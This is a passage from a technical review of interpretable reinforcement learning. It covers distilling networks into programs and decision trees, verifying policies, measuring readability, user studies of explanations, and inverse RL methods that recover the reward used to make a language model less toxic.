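The original networks had β = 1. Setting β to 0.5 halves the benefit of speed but leaves the penalties unchanged, so networks learn to drive more cautiously. The last column below gives the average lap time and, in brackets, the share of cautious networks that finished, among those that had learned to complete their training track.

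| New track | Trained on | Program | Original network | Cautious networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG Track 2 | CG-Speedway-1 | 1:40 | Crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | CG-Speedway-1 | 1:51 | Crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 (69%) |
| Alpine 2 | Aalborg | 3:16 | Crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | Aalborg | 3:19 | Crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 (100%) |

A network can therefore transfer as well as a program if its reward doesn't push it to drive at the limit. But the percentages leave out many failures. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete CG-Speedway-1, and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg. About a third of all the networks trained on CG-Speedway-1 could finish each new track.

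Slow driving can't be the whole explanation either. The cautious networks were slower than the program on CG-Speedway-1 (1:17 against 1:01), yet the program finished both new tracks in all three of its runs. This suggests that the program's simple form also helped, though three runs are too few to be sure.

A further reason is that programs often use fewer inputs. Rajabpour and colleagues tested this in Karel, a grid world in which an agent moves around and picks up markers. Earlier studies had compared programs that check only nearby cells with networks that saw the whole grid or had a complicated form of memory. Rajabpour and colleagues instead gave a simple network the same local view as the programs, plus its own last action. After training on grids no larger than 12 by 12, the network scored perfectly on 100 by 100 grids in four of five tasks, while the programs did so in two.

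In a parking task, two of 30 programs escaped from all 100 of the tighter test spaces, while none of the 15 networks did. But on average the networks escaped slightly more often, 18% of the time against 16% for the programs.

Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that researchers need tasks in which a program can do something that networks struggle to learn. Their example is finding the shortest path through a maze with few walls, where the agent has to keep track of the cells it has visited. FunSearch, the evolutionary search that produced the animal-learning programs, wrote breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that works on a maze of any size. A network with memory succeeded about 10% of the time, even on small mazes. However, the comparison wasn't equal, because breadth-first search jumps between distant cells, which an agent walking through the maze can't do.

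### Decision trees that copy the decisions that matter

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, also started from a trained network but distilled it into a decision tree. Their method, VIPER, lets the current tree act, asks the network for its preferred action in each situation that comes up, and fits a new tree to all the data so far. An older method, DAgger, does the same but treats every disagreement with the network as equally serious. VIPER chooses training examples in proportion to how much a mistake would cost:

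weight of situation s = V(s) − (lowest Q(s, a) of any action a)

V(s) is the value of following the network from s, and the Q-values also come from the network. In the video game Pong, for example, the player's next move matters little while the ball is far away. If the best move is worth 10 and the worst 9.9, the weight is 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the values might be 10 and 2, so the weight is 8. The second situation appears 80 times as often in the data used to fit the tree.

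VIPER produces much smaller trees than DAgger. It needed 769 nodes to play Pong perfectly, while DAgger needed 7,967. For cart-pole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, a tree with one test and two actions was enough, for a total of three nodes. But controlling a simulated running robot took 9,757 nodes, and the tree still scored slightly below the network.

A computer can list the tests behind any single action in such a tree. But *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can't work through a large tree by hand. VIPER's trees can also be larger than their performance requires, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

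### Proving what a policy will do

Bastani and colleagues chose trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. They demonstrated this on a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that never missed the ball in 50 test games. They then described the game and the tree as linear inequalities and used a solver, Z3, to search for any permitted starting position from which the tree would lose.

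Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers located the part of the tree responsible and added one test at the top that chose a safer action in that situation. Z3 then proved in less than five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The proof covers every permitted start, including those that never came up in test games. It depends on the simplified game's exact rules, which the researchers didn't have for the real Atari version.

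For that version, they instead calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree output a different action. This took under three seconds for each of five situations. A tool for checking neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of them and timed out on the fifth after an hour.

Verma and colleagues proved that if RPM is between 0 and 1 and TrackPos is between −1 and 1, their driving program's acceleration output always stays between −54.53 and 53.03. The range is so wide because the program multiplies any change in RPM by 48.79. The researchers acknowledge that these limits aren't very useful here, because the simulator cuts off extreme actions. They also proved that when the last few RPM readings change by less than 0.006 in total, acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. This second result is closer to what a passenger would care about,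 but neither result shows that the car will stay on the road.

### Improving the network and the program together

Imitating a finished network has a drawback: its best strategy may be one that no short program can express. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore alternate between the two. Their method, PROPEL, begins with a program and trains a network to add corrections to it:

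combined action = program's action + λ × network's correction

The number λ keeps the corrections small. PROPEL then searches for a new program that imitates the combined policy. Once it has one, it discards the old corrections and repeats the process. Suppose the program accelerates by 0.3 in some situation, and the network learns that adding 0.1 earns more reward. The next program should output 0.4 there. If the sketch doesn't allow this, PROPEL looks for the closest program that it does allow, and the next network learns to correct the remaining difference. The researchers call the imitation step a *projection* because it replaces the combined policy with the nearest one that the language can express.

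Each method was run 25 times on five tracks. The table gives the median lap times in seconds for four of the tracks and, in brackets, the share of runs that crashed.

| Track | Network | Program from the 2018 search | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 94 (4%) | 78 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 147 (12%) | 110 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | No median (68%) | No median (68%) | 125 (16%) | 119 (24%) |
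| Alpine 2 | No median (92%) | No median (92%) | 257 (16%) | 236 (36%) |

The 2018 search failed wherever its network failed. PROPEL was faster and crashed less. Some of its reliability came from its starting point, a simple handwritten controller that never crashed but took more than five minutes to lap G-Track. When PROPEL started from a trained network instead, it failed on several tracks.

The resulting acceleration program has the same form as the one from 2018. It uses the same two sensors and switches between engine speed targets of 0.45 and 0.39, but it applies the higher target in a band 11 times as wide.

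Programs also transferred less well to new tracks in this study. Training on one of the five tracks and testing on another gives 20 combinations. PROPEL's programs completed a lap in most runs for 10 of them, while the networks did so for 2. Programs trained on G-Track, for example, usually finished on E-Road but crashed on the other three tracks.

### Choosing between rules that people already use

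Programs are easier to understand when their parts are already familiar. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) study factories where each job must pass through several machines in a fixed order, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Factories often choose the next job with simple rules, such as taking the one with the shortest next operation. Each rule works well only in some conditions, so Hu and colleagues look for a program that switches between these familiar rules.

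Their method, ProRL, doesn't need a neural network to imitate. It makes random changes to the structure of the current program, tunes the numbers in each new version by running it on scheduling problems, and keeps the best. One of the resulting programs is:

| Condition, in the order the program checks them | Job to choose next |
|---|---|
| 1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0 | The one with the most work remaining |
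| −1.11 − 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO − 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0 | The one with the fewest operations remaining |
| Neither of these | The one with the shortest next operation |

AM is the share of machines that are free, and AO is the share of operations that are available. LD measures how evenly the load is spread over machines, JD measures how evenly the remaining time is spread over jobs, and ST measures the balance of the shortest remaining operations.

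If all five measures are 0.5, the first condition is 0.235, so the program chooses the job with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.9, the first condition falls to −0.50 and the second is 0.60, so the program switches to the job with the fewest operations remaining.

A factory manager would recognise all three rules and could check any decision with a calculator. The conditions for switching between them are harder to put into words because each combines five measures, whereas the driving program's condition depends only on whether the car is in the middle of the track.

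Hu and colleagues report that ProRL beat traditional rules and neural methods on standard scheduling problems, even when trained on only 100 schedules. On large problems, it came close to or beat a conventional solver given an hour per problem.

### Policies written by language models

A language model can write a policy without a special programming language or a sketch. In *Code as Policies* (2023), a language model writes Python programs that combine a robot's basic movements. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews this system among others.

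Language models are better at proposing a controller's structure than at choosing its numerical parameters. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) therefore uses a language model to write the program and a numerical search to tune its parameters, much as PIRL separates structure from parameters. In *Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026), generated code sets the structure, demonstrations provide the parameters, and reinforcement learning then improves the result. For games with several players, *PolicyEvolve* (2025) keeps a pool of the strongest programs and prompts a language model to improve on them.

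By late 2026, coding agents could manage the whole process. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the source code of various simulated environments. Running on GPT-6 Astra, Codex studied the code, wrote a policy, tested it and revised it without human help. The finished program ran without a language model.

These programs beat a standard reinforcement learning method on 15 of 16 tasks, usually after far less experience. In a task where the agent must find a key and open a door, Codex needed 1,789 steps of experience to reach 80% success, while DreamerV3, a strong learning method, needed 400,000. The programs did worse at controlling walking robots and robotic hands from recorded data. On the walking tasks, they averaged 59.9 points, compared with 80.6 for the best learning method.

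Without access to the source code, Codex did equally well on five of the 16 tasks and slightly better on three. Access helped most in difficult cases, such as a kitchen task with few successful recordings, where it raised the average score from 41 to 96.

One of the programs controls a team in the strategy game StarCraft. The team has Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and Zealots, which fight at close range. Here are some of its rules:

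- A Stalker retreats if an enemy Zealot comes within 2.8 units.
- For a few steps after a Stalker has attacked, it retreats if an enemy Zealot is within 5.7 units.
- A Zealot attacks the enemy Stalker with the lowest score, which adds up distance, health and shields, with the most weight on distance.

The wider retreat distance after an attack makes the Stalkers alternate between shooting and backing away. The Zealots don't communicate, but they often choose the same target because they all use the same formula. Zhang and colleagues observed both behaviours in recorded battles. The program won every battle in its final check, while the standard method won about 6%.

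The code also has a line that applies the Zealot rule only when the observation contains exactly 136 numbers, the observation's size on this map, so a reader can tell in advance that the rule won't work elsewhere. Programs for four grid-world tasks also depended on the observation's size. They succeeded every time with a view of 7 by 7 cells, but no more than 1% of the time when the researchers reduced the view to 5 by 5. After Codex rewrote them once, without any further practice, they succeeded at least 98% of the time.

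Writing a policy in Python doesn't guarantee that people can understand it. Given only 10 recordings of a running robot, Codex wrote a program that compares the robot's current state with the recorded states and blends the recorded actions using a statistical formula. The code may be short, but the robot's behaviour depends on thousands of recorded numbers, and nobody could work out how the robot runs by reading them.

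### How short can an optimal program be?

These experiments don't show whether a short program could match the best possible policy. In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024) answer this question for one kind of grid world, a square divided into regions that each allow movement only in certain directions. The agent has to get from a fixed start to a target region in as few moves as possible.

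The simplest policy would assign one direction to each region, but this isn't always enough because the best path may cross the same region twice in different directions. The researchers therefore use a language of subgoals and loops. An instruction specifies an edge and which edge the agent should head for next, and a loop repeats a group of instructions until the agent reaches a given edge.

One of their examples has a target surrounded by four regions that force the agent to spiral inwards. The program has one instruction for each of the four boundaries between these regions. Three of the instructions send the agent to the next boundary, and the fourth sends it to the target if it can get there and otherwise to the next boundary. The program repeats these instructions until the agent reaches the target. Unlike a list of moves, the program doesn't get longer when the spiral has more turns.

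Shabadi and colleagues prove that if the target can be reached, some optimal program is no longer than a constant times the fourth power of the number of regions, regardless of the path's length. This limit is very loose: for the spiral's five regions, their calculation gives a maximum of 3,900 instructions, but four are enough.

The theorem assumes that the world is flat and fully known, that every move works as planned, and that storing a position takes a fixed amount of memory however precise it is. It doesn't cover race tracks or factories. A program can also be short by the theorem's standard and still be too long for a person to follow. The researchers leave open whether much shorter programs could do nearly as well as the optimal one.

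### What the program leaves out

The driving program shows which sensors affect the car and when its behaviour changes, but it doesn't show how the network drives. The program uses only two of the network's 29 sensors, which is no evidence that the network ignores the other 27. The program also finished E-Road, where the network crashed after 1,902 metres, and the Pong tree lost from a starting position where its network didn't. These differences don't matter if engineers install the program, because it is then the policy. But if they install the network and offer the program as an explanation, they need to check how often the two agree, especially in unfamiliar situations.

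A program may also leave out the goal. The spiral program includes its destination, but nothing in the driving program refers to finishing a lap or going fast. A reader can't tell from the program why the engine speed target is 0.40 and not higher. The designers might have wanted a cautious driver, or the search might have failed to find a faster program that kept the car on the track. The second explanation is correct here, because the published reward favoured speed and the network trained on it drove much faster.

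## How is readability measured, and does it cost performance?

Researchers often call a policy or a reward interpretable because it takes the form of a tree or a few lines of code, which they assume people can understand. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, reported that nobody had systematically tested this assumption for programmatic policies. They also pointed out that being a program doesn't guarantee that a policy is interpretable, because a neural network is a program too, written in a language for adding layers and units.

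### Following one decision or reading the whole model

Most attempts to measure readability start from simulatability. Lipton (2016) suggests in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a person who fully understands a model should be able to work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. Simulatability can refer to the amount of calculation needed for one output or to the size of the whole model, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

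A decision tree can be easier to follow through a single decision than a neural network, but longer to read in full. If every path in a tree has ten tests, following one decision takes ten comparisons, but the whole tree contains 1,023 tests. A neural network with four inputs, two layers of four units and two outputs has only 50 parameters, but working out a decision involves all of them. Lipton concludes that trees, rule lists and linear models aren't automatically interpretable, and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network.

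A person can follow a calculation without knowing what its numbers represent. Lipton therefore describes a second property, decomposability, which requires every input and parameter to have an intuitive meaning. GRACE's Hopper reward is not decomposable because its features are unnamed. Even weights on named features can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model may link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

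No standard test of simulatability exists. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) surveyed people and counted how many multiple-choice questions about a formula's output they answered correctly.

### Measuring readability by computer

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) looked for readability measurements that a computer could make, because studies with people are slow and expensive. They distilled expert neural networks into about 40,000 simpler policies. Roughly 35,000 were for classic control (small standard problems such as cart-pole and mountain car), 5,000 for simulated MuJoCo robots and 400 for Atari games. The policies were linear formulas, decision trees, "oblique" trees whose tests combine several features, and small neural networks.

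The researchers measured how long each policy took to choose an action, as a proxy for the effort of following one decision. They also measured each policy's size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

These measurements would mean little for policies in their usual form. A Python program can run a linear policy for mountain car with a single instruction, `policy.predict(s)`, which leaves all the arithmetic inside a software library. Libraries also use shortcuts, such as processing many numbers at once. When Kohler and colleagues measured policies in this form, those of the same kind got nearly the same scores, however many parameters they had. They therefore rewrote every policy as plain step-by-step code, which they call unfolding. The unfolded mountain car policy calculates three scores from the car's position p and velocity v, and takes the action with the highest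 score:

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575 |
| Don't push | −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63 |
| Push right | −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054 |

Suppose the car is at −0.5 and moving right at 0.03. The scores are −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so it pushes right. If it is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so it pushes left. The car pushes in the direction it is already moving, which is how a weak car builds enough speed to climb the hill. Unfolding shows the reader this arithmetic, and the running time now reflects every step.

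Trees were easier to read than neural networks when judged by running time, but networks could be easier than trees with a similar number of parameters when judged by size. This is the pattern Lipton described, and no kind of policy was best on both measures.

Kohler and colleagues say their measurements lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, but they did not run a user study of their own. A processor can multiply two numbers almost as quickly as it compares them, while most people find it much easier to answer "is the altitude below 50?" than to calculate 30.830 × 0.03. Neither measurement depends on whether the features mean anything to a reader. The scores are therefore more convincing for comparing a large tree with a small one than for comparing a tree with a network.

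Kohler and colleagues also tested whether simpler policies are easier to verify. They generated 500 random questions per environment, each asking whether any state in one range could lead to an action in another. For a lunar lander, a useful question is whether the policy would ever push downwards close to the ground. Among neural networks, the time needed to prove that no such state exists grew roughly exponentially with the network's running time and size. They left out trees because verifying them requires different software. They also object to VIPER's comparison of verification times for trees and networks, because the software may account for part of the difference.

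### Rebuilding a program from its description

Bashir and colleagues use language models in place of human readers. One copy of GPT-4 describes a program in ordinary language, without going through it line by line. A second copy receives only the description and the rules of the programming language, and tries five times to reconstruct the program. A third copy checks the description for programming jargon, so that the first can't just restate the code. The score is based on how closely the best of the five attempts matches the original program's behavior.

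The researchers first tried this on ten standard tasks, such as sorting a list. For each task they had a plain program and a winning entry from a contest for unreadable code. GPT-4 rebuilt all the plain programs and none of the unreadable ones. Its description of one unreadable program referred to items marked "greater than normal" without making clear what that meant.

They then used 20 computer-generated policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build and fight. To make the policies harder to read, they added lines that had no effect on play. The table shows how often the two programs chose the same action and how often they got the same result against the same opponent.

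| Programs compared | Same action | Same result |
|---|---|---|
| Original and its reconstruction | 94% | 84% |
| With 10 useless lines added, and its reconstruction | 87% | 71% |
| With 23 useless lines added, and its reconstruction | 73% | 49% |
| Original and another program chosen at random | 73% | 62% |

The scores fall as the programs get harder to read. But 73% agreement on actions is only the baseline, because any two programs from this set choose the same action about that often. Workers spend much of the game gathering resources, so even policies with quite different strategies choose many of the same actions. For policies written by people, agreement on actions fell only from 98% to 85%, even with 71 useless lines.

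Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may know more about strategy games than the people the explanation is for. The score also depends on which model is used. A newer model than GPT-4 might rebuild some of the contest entries, which would raise their scores without making them easier for people to read. The researchers still consider studies with people the gold standard.

### What people learn from an explained reward

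Sanneman and Shah ran such studies on rewards in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). People understood a reward less well, and had to work harder, when it had more features. Giving people the reward directly worked well however complex it was, but taking in complete information was more work. Abstractions, which group related features, were the next best for understanding and reduced the workload when the reward was complex.

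Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, then measured the error that grouping introduces. They gave 51 people heat maps of a 5 by 5 grid whose squares had rewards between −1 and 1. Each map divided the grid into one to eight regions. The researchers calculated each map's *distortion*, the average squared error from predicting that each square's reward equals its region's average. Suppose four squares have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.6 and −1. Grouping the first two and the last two gives predictions of 0.9 and −0.8 and a distortion of 0.025. Putting all four in one group gives a distortion of about 0.75.

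Participants ranked features of the reward by importance, then drew the best path they could from a start to a goal. The path's score was

1 − (best possible reward − reward of the person's path) / (best possible reward − worst possible reward)

If the best path earns 6, the worst earns −4 and the person's path earns 4, the score is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

People did worse on both tasks when distortion was higher. Distortion's correlation with the ranking score was −0.97 when rewards changed smoothly across the grid and −0.83 when they were random. For the path score, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.68, respectively. Maps with more detail took more work to use, but this was statistically clear only for the random grid.

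In a second experiment, 47 people learned a reward that depended on how blue a square was. More accurate explanations again improved their rankings but had no reliable effect on their paths. Sanneman and colleagues suspect the colour maps were too complicated. Whatever the cause, an explanation can help people learn what an agent values without helping them work out what it should do. A statistical analysis in Sanneman's thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), also separated knowing a reward's features and weights from knowing the behaviour that follows from them.

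An explanation can also be judged by what people do with it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people taught a robot by demonstration, and the robot learned a better reward when it first explained which features it was uncertain about. The explanations did not significantly change people's workload, which averaged 25.6 with explanations and 28.1 without guidance.

### Feeling sure and being right

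*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) tested whether people could find a fault in an agent by asking to see particular behaviour. The system lets a user describe a situation with drop-down menus, such as a car that starts in lane 1 behind another car and finishes in lane 4. It then searches recordings of the agent and plays matching clips. It works with any policy, because the user never reads the policy.

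The system was easy enough to use. After about ten minutes of training, 40 people with no special background answered multiple-choice questions about the queries. On four of the six questions, about 90% chose the right answer from four options. But the questions tested whether people understood the system, not the agent.

The second study tested how well 13 graduate students understood the agent. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then tried to hit other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT to look for what triggered this change. The other five watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that selects important moments. At the first stage, students could give several guesses, and scored 2 if the exact trigger was among them. An exact final answer scored 3 and a partly correct one scored 1.

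| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for first guesses | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for final answer | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Exact final answers | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |

Students using ASQ-IT could test their guesses, and four of them improved their answers. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS students had the correct trigger but then rejected it. Their lower score is partly due to the scoring method, because a student who began with 2 points had to finish with either more or fewer. With so few students, the difference in final scores might also be due to chance.

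ASQ-IT's users were clearly more satisfied and felt more in control. But half of them gave a wrong or incomplete answer, and at least one became more confident in an answer that was only partly right.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that a new kind of summary helped people answer questions about how several agents coordinate, but people showed only a limited preference for it. They may have preferred the older summary's flowchart style because it was familiar. Satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor substitute for test questions. Similarly, the preference of nine clinicians for INTERPOLE's record of beliefs doesn't show what they learned from it, since nobody tested them.

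Some newer studies test people on the policy itself. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 people trained in reinforcement learning were shown a decision tree and situations from the game MsPacman, and worked out which action the tree would choose. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses the same kind of task, and separately asks people to rate how much they trust an agent after watching it play.

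The first task measures simulatability directly. But the tree in ReShap takes its inputs from a neural network that condenses the screen into 16 numbers. Someone could correctly follow a test on one of these numbers without knowing whether the number relates to a ghost or a wall. The trust ratings depend on how well the agent seems to play, so they don't show whether anyone understands the tree.

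### When a copy agrees but misleads

A person who correctly predicts what the tree will do may still be wrong about the neural network it was distilled from. Researchers usually measure faithfulness by how often the tree and the network choose the same action, which they call fidelity. Like DAgger, fidelity does not account for how much each disagreement matters.

Suppose we record a network driving a car for 1,000 steps. In 20 of them, a pedestrian steps into the road and the network brakes. We then compare two trees that copy it:

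| | Tree A never brakes | Tree B steers slightly differently |
|---|---|---|
| Steps where it disagrees with the network | 20 | 100 |
| Fidelity | 98% | 90% |
| Reward lost per disagreement | 50 | 0.1 |
| Total reward lost | 1,000 | 10 |

Tree A has the higher fidelity, but anyone who relied on it would conclude that the network ignores pedestrians. VIPER reduces this problem by giving extra weight to serious mistakes. The same problem arose in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026), which simplified trees by removing the parts that an agent used least. Some rarely used parts turned out to be crucial, so the method checks the agent's reward after each round of cuts and reverses any that lower it too much.

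Fidelity also depends on which situations the test includes. One of the MsPacman networks that Qian and colleagues trained took the same action throughout the recorded play. A decision tree with a single leaf would match it perfectly but would not show what the network might do in other situations.

Even rare disagreements add up over a long task. If a tree has a 1% chance of disagreeing with the network at each step, about 87% of 200-step episodes will contain at least one disagreement. After the first, the tree can drift as cloned policies do, and a score based on the network's own recordings may no longer apply. Kohler and colleagues found that trees and other simple policies performed better on classic control and MuJoCo when they also learned from situations they reached themselves.

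Good performance doesn't prove faithfulness either. On a lunar lander task, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 233 on average, while the network it was copied from scored 149. An engineer might reasonably use the tree, but it evidently lacks some of the network's faults, so studying it is a bad way to find them.

### Does a readable policy perform worse?

Using a small, readable tree as the policy doesn't always reduce performance. On the lunar lander, a small tree beat the network that training produced. The best possible network is at least as good as the best possible small tree, because a large network can closely imitate any small tree, but training doesn't always find the best network.

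Ringer and Tokic's results show how much the cost varies between tasks. Their trees had up to 1,024 leaves.

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer robot | 355 | 355 |
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
| Two-legged walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 8,898 | 5,023 |

Using a tree reduced performance little or not at all on the first three tasks, but a lot on the other two. A tree with 1,024 leaves is hard to read, so the effect of pruning also matters. On most tasks, reward held up during pruning until a certain point and then dropped sharply. On a version of the lunar lander with continuous controls, the network scored 262, while the tree scored 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 leaves and 206 with 32 leaves. This tree therefore kept most of its performance after losing 97% of its leaves. Scores varied by about 100 or more between episodes,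 so the dip and recovery may be partly noise.

Kohler and colleagues also found that the best compromise between readability and reward depends on the task. It was a small neural network for the lunar lander and a tree for Pong. In Pong, policies had to be fairly simple to succeed, perhaps because simple policies are less likely to overfit. None of the simplified policies could solve Seaquest, where each state consists of 180 numbers, compared with 20 in Pong. The number of values in the state was the strongest predictor of how long a good policy took to run.

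The Atari results warrant some caution because they come from only four games, and the policies received the positions of objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. A tree that tests the ball's position is readable only because another system has already found the ball.

Whether readability appears to reduce performance also depends on the standard of comparison. Kohler and colleagues count HalfCheetah as solved at a score of 3,000. Ringer and Tokic's tree easily exceeds that score, so it shows no loss by this standard, but it scores 44% less than its network. The driving programs have worse lap times than their networks but are better at finishing a new track.

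Some of the lost performance may come from copying a network rather than from using a tree. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trains trees directly on the task by adjusting all their tests together, which avoids the information lost in distillation. A distilled tree's score can therefore overstate the performance lost to readability, although a small tree trained directly is still limited on a task like Seaquest. An engineer can measure the loss on a particular task by training readable policies of several sizes and comparing them with a network. If the loss is small, the engineer can install the readable policy and avoid the problem of faithfulness.

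## Can inverse reinforcement learning recover what a language model was trained to do?

Engineers can sometimes replace a robot's neural network with a small decision tree, but nobody has a readable program that could replace a language model, so explaining a language model requires explaining the network itself. Several research groups have tried to do this by inferring a reward from a model's answers and comparing it with the reward used in training.

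Most of them simplify the decision process described earlier, in which every token is an action. They treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action, after which the episode ends. With one step, there is no discount factor to guess, and potential shaping can only add the same constant to the reward of every answer to a given prompt.

The analyst gives the same prompts to two versions of the model, one from before RLHF and one from after, and looks for a reward that scores the later version's answers higher. If the earlier version completes "The manager is" with "horrible" and the later one with "pleasant", the reward should be higher for "pleasant".

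### Recovering a penalty on toxic language

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied this idea to two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They made the models less toxic through RLHF, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward.

The recovered reward is

R(o) = w · h(o) + b

where o is the answer and h(o) is the list of numbers that represents it inside the model from before RLHF. The method learns only w and b. For each pair of answers, let x be the preferred answer's reward minus the other's. The loss is −x if x is positive and −2x if it is negative. Ranking a pair correctly by 3 points therefore gives a loss of −3, while ranking it wrongly by 3 points gives a loss of 6.

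Joselowitz and colleagues chose a linear reward so that people could interpret its weights. But the numbers in h(o) aren't labelled with what they represent, so people have to score sentences with the reward to see which ones get high scores. The researchers did this with 250 toxic and 250 non-toxic online comments.

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments that the recovered reward identified | 50% | 95% |
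| Non-toxic comments that it identified | 99% | 74% |

These figures imply accuracies of about 75% and 85%, lower than the 84% and 89% that the paper gives as its main results.

A recovered reward can also identify toxic comments correctly and still differ from the training reward, because the classifier used in training made mistakes. The larger model's recovered reward matched that classifier on 72% of the comments, while another recovered reward, which labeled every comment non-toxic, matched it on 64%. In 15% of cases, the larger model's reward was right where the classifier was wrong. These cases count as errors in reconstructing the training reward, even though they would be improvements in a toxicity filter.

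The researchers also knew the goal of the training and used it to choose their examples. In a preliminary experiment, they took only non-toxic answers from the trained model and only toxic answers from the earlier one. In the main experiment, each round of fitting compared 50 toxic sentences with 50 non-toxic ones. This makes toxicity the most obvious difference for a reward to capture. An auditor who didn't know the goal couldn't sort the examples this way.

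A more practical test is to retrain the original model with the recovered reward. The table shows how often each model produced toxic text.

| Model | Before RLHF | True reward | Recovered reward | Reward recovered after failed RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

The recovered reward worked about as well as the true one for the smaller model. It also matched the true reward for the larger model, but this is weak evidence because the original training had barely reduced that model's toxicity.

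The last column comes from models whose answers hardly changed during RLHF, so there was almost nothing for a reward to explain. The smaller model's recovered reward gave toxic and non-toxic comments nearly the same average score (about 406 and 407). An auditor could treat a result like this as a sign that the training had failed.

Sixty passes over the data produced 60 rewards for the smaller model. Even after successful training, eight of them performed about equally well. Some heavily penalized toxic comments, while others gave large bonuses to non-toxic ones. A penalty of 10 for toxicity and a bonus of 10 for its absence lead to the same choice between two answers, so the differences come at least partly from the fitting and are poor evidence about what people want. Joselowitz and colleagues nevertheless consider the variety useful because each reward could represent a different human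 preference.

### Concentrating on the pairs a reward gets wrong

Many pairs of answers teach the analyst little, because almost any sensible reward ranks them correctly. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, therefore give extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Their method, failure-aware IRL, repeats these steps:

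1. Score both answers in each pair and calculate the margin, which is the trained model's score minus the earlier model's.
2. Mark the pair as a failure if the margin is below a threshold. If people have labelled the answers as toxic or non-toxic, also mark any pair in which the reward contradicts a label.
3. Fit a main reward to all the pairs and a correction to the failures only. The final reward is the sum of the two.
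4. Reduce the threshold and the extra weight on failures, so that the correction doesn't end up fitting noise.

In one version, the loss for a pair is how far its margin falls below 0.8. A margin of 0.9 gives a loss of zero, and a margin of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.7. Failures have to reach a larger margin. If that larger margin were 1.2, the pair with a margin of 0.1 would have a loss of 1.1.

Patel and colleagues tested the method on 20,000 pairs of answers from each of several small models. When they retrained one of these models with the failure-aware reward, about 6% of its answers were toxic, compared with 9% with the standard IRL reward and 4% with the true reward.

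They also measured how closely the recovered rewards matched the true one, using a form of the STARC distance that runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for an exact reversal. These are the results for the maximum-entropy version on Pythia-410M:

| Method | Toxic and non-toxic answers ranked correctly | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 88.5% | 0.71 |
| Failure-aware, using labels | 90.9% | 0.63 |
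| Failure-aware, using margins only | 92.2% | 0.82 |

The version without labels was the best classifier but had the least accurate reward. The paper's text instead gives this version the lowest distance, which would make its reward the most accurate. An auditor would normally have to use this version, since providing labels requires knowing what the training was meant to achieve.

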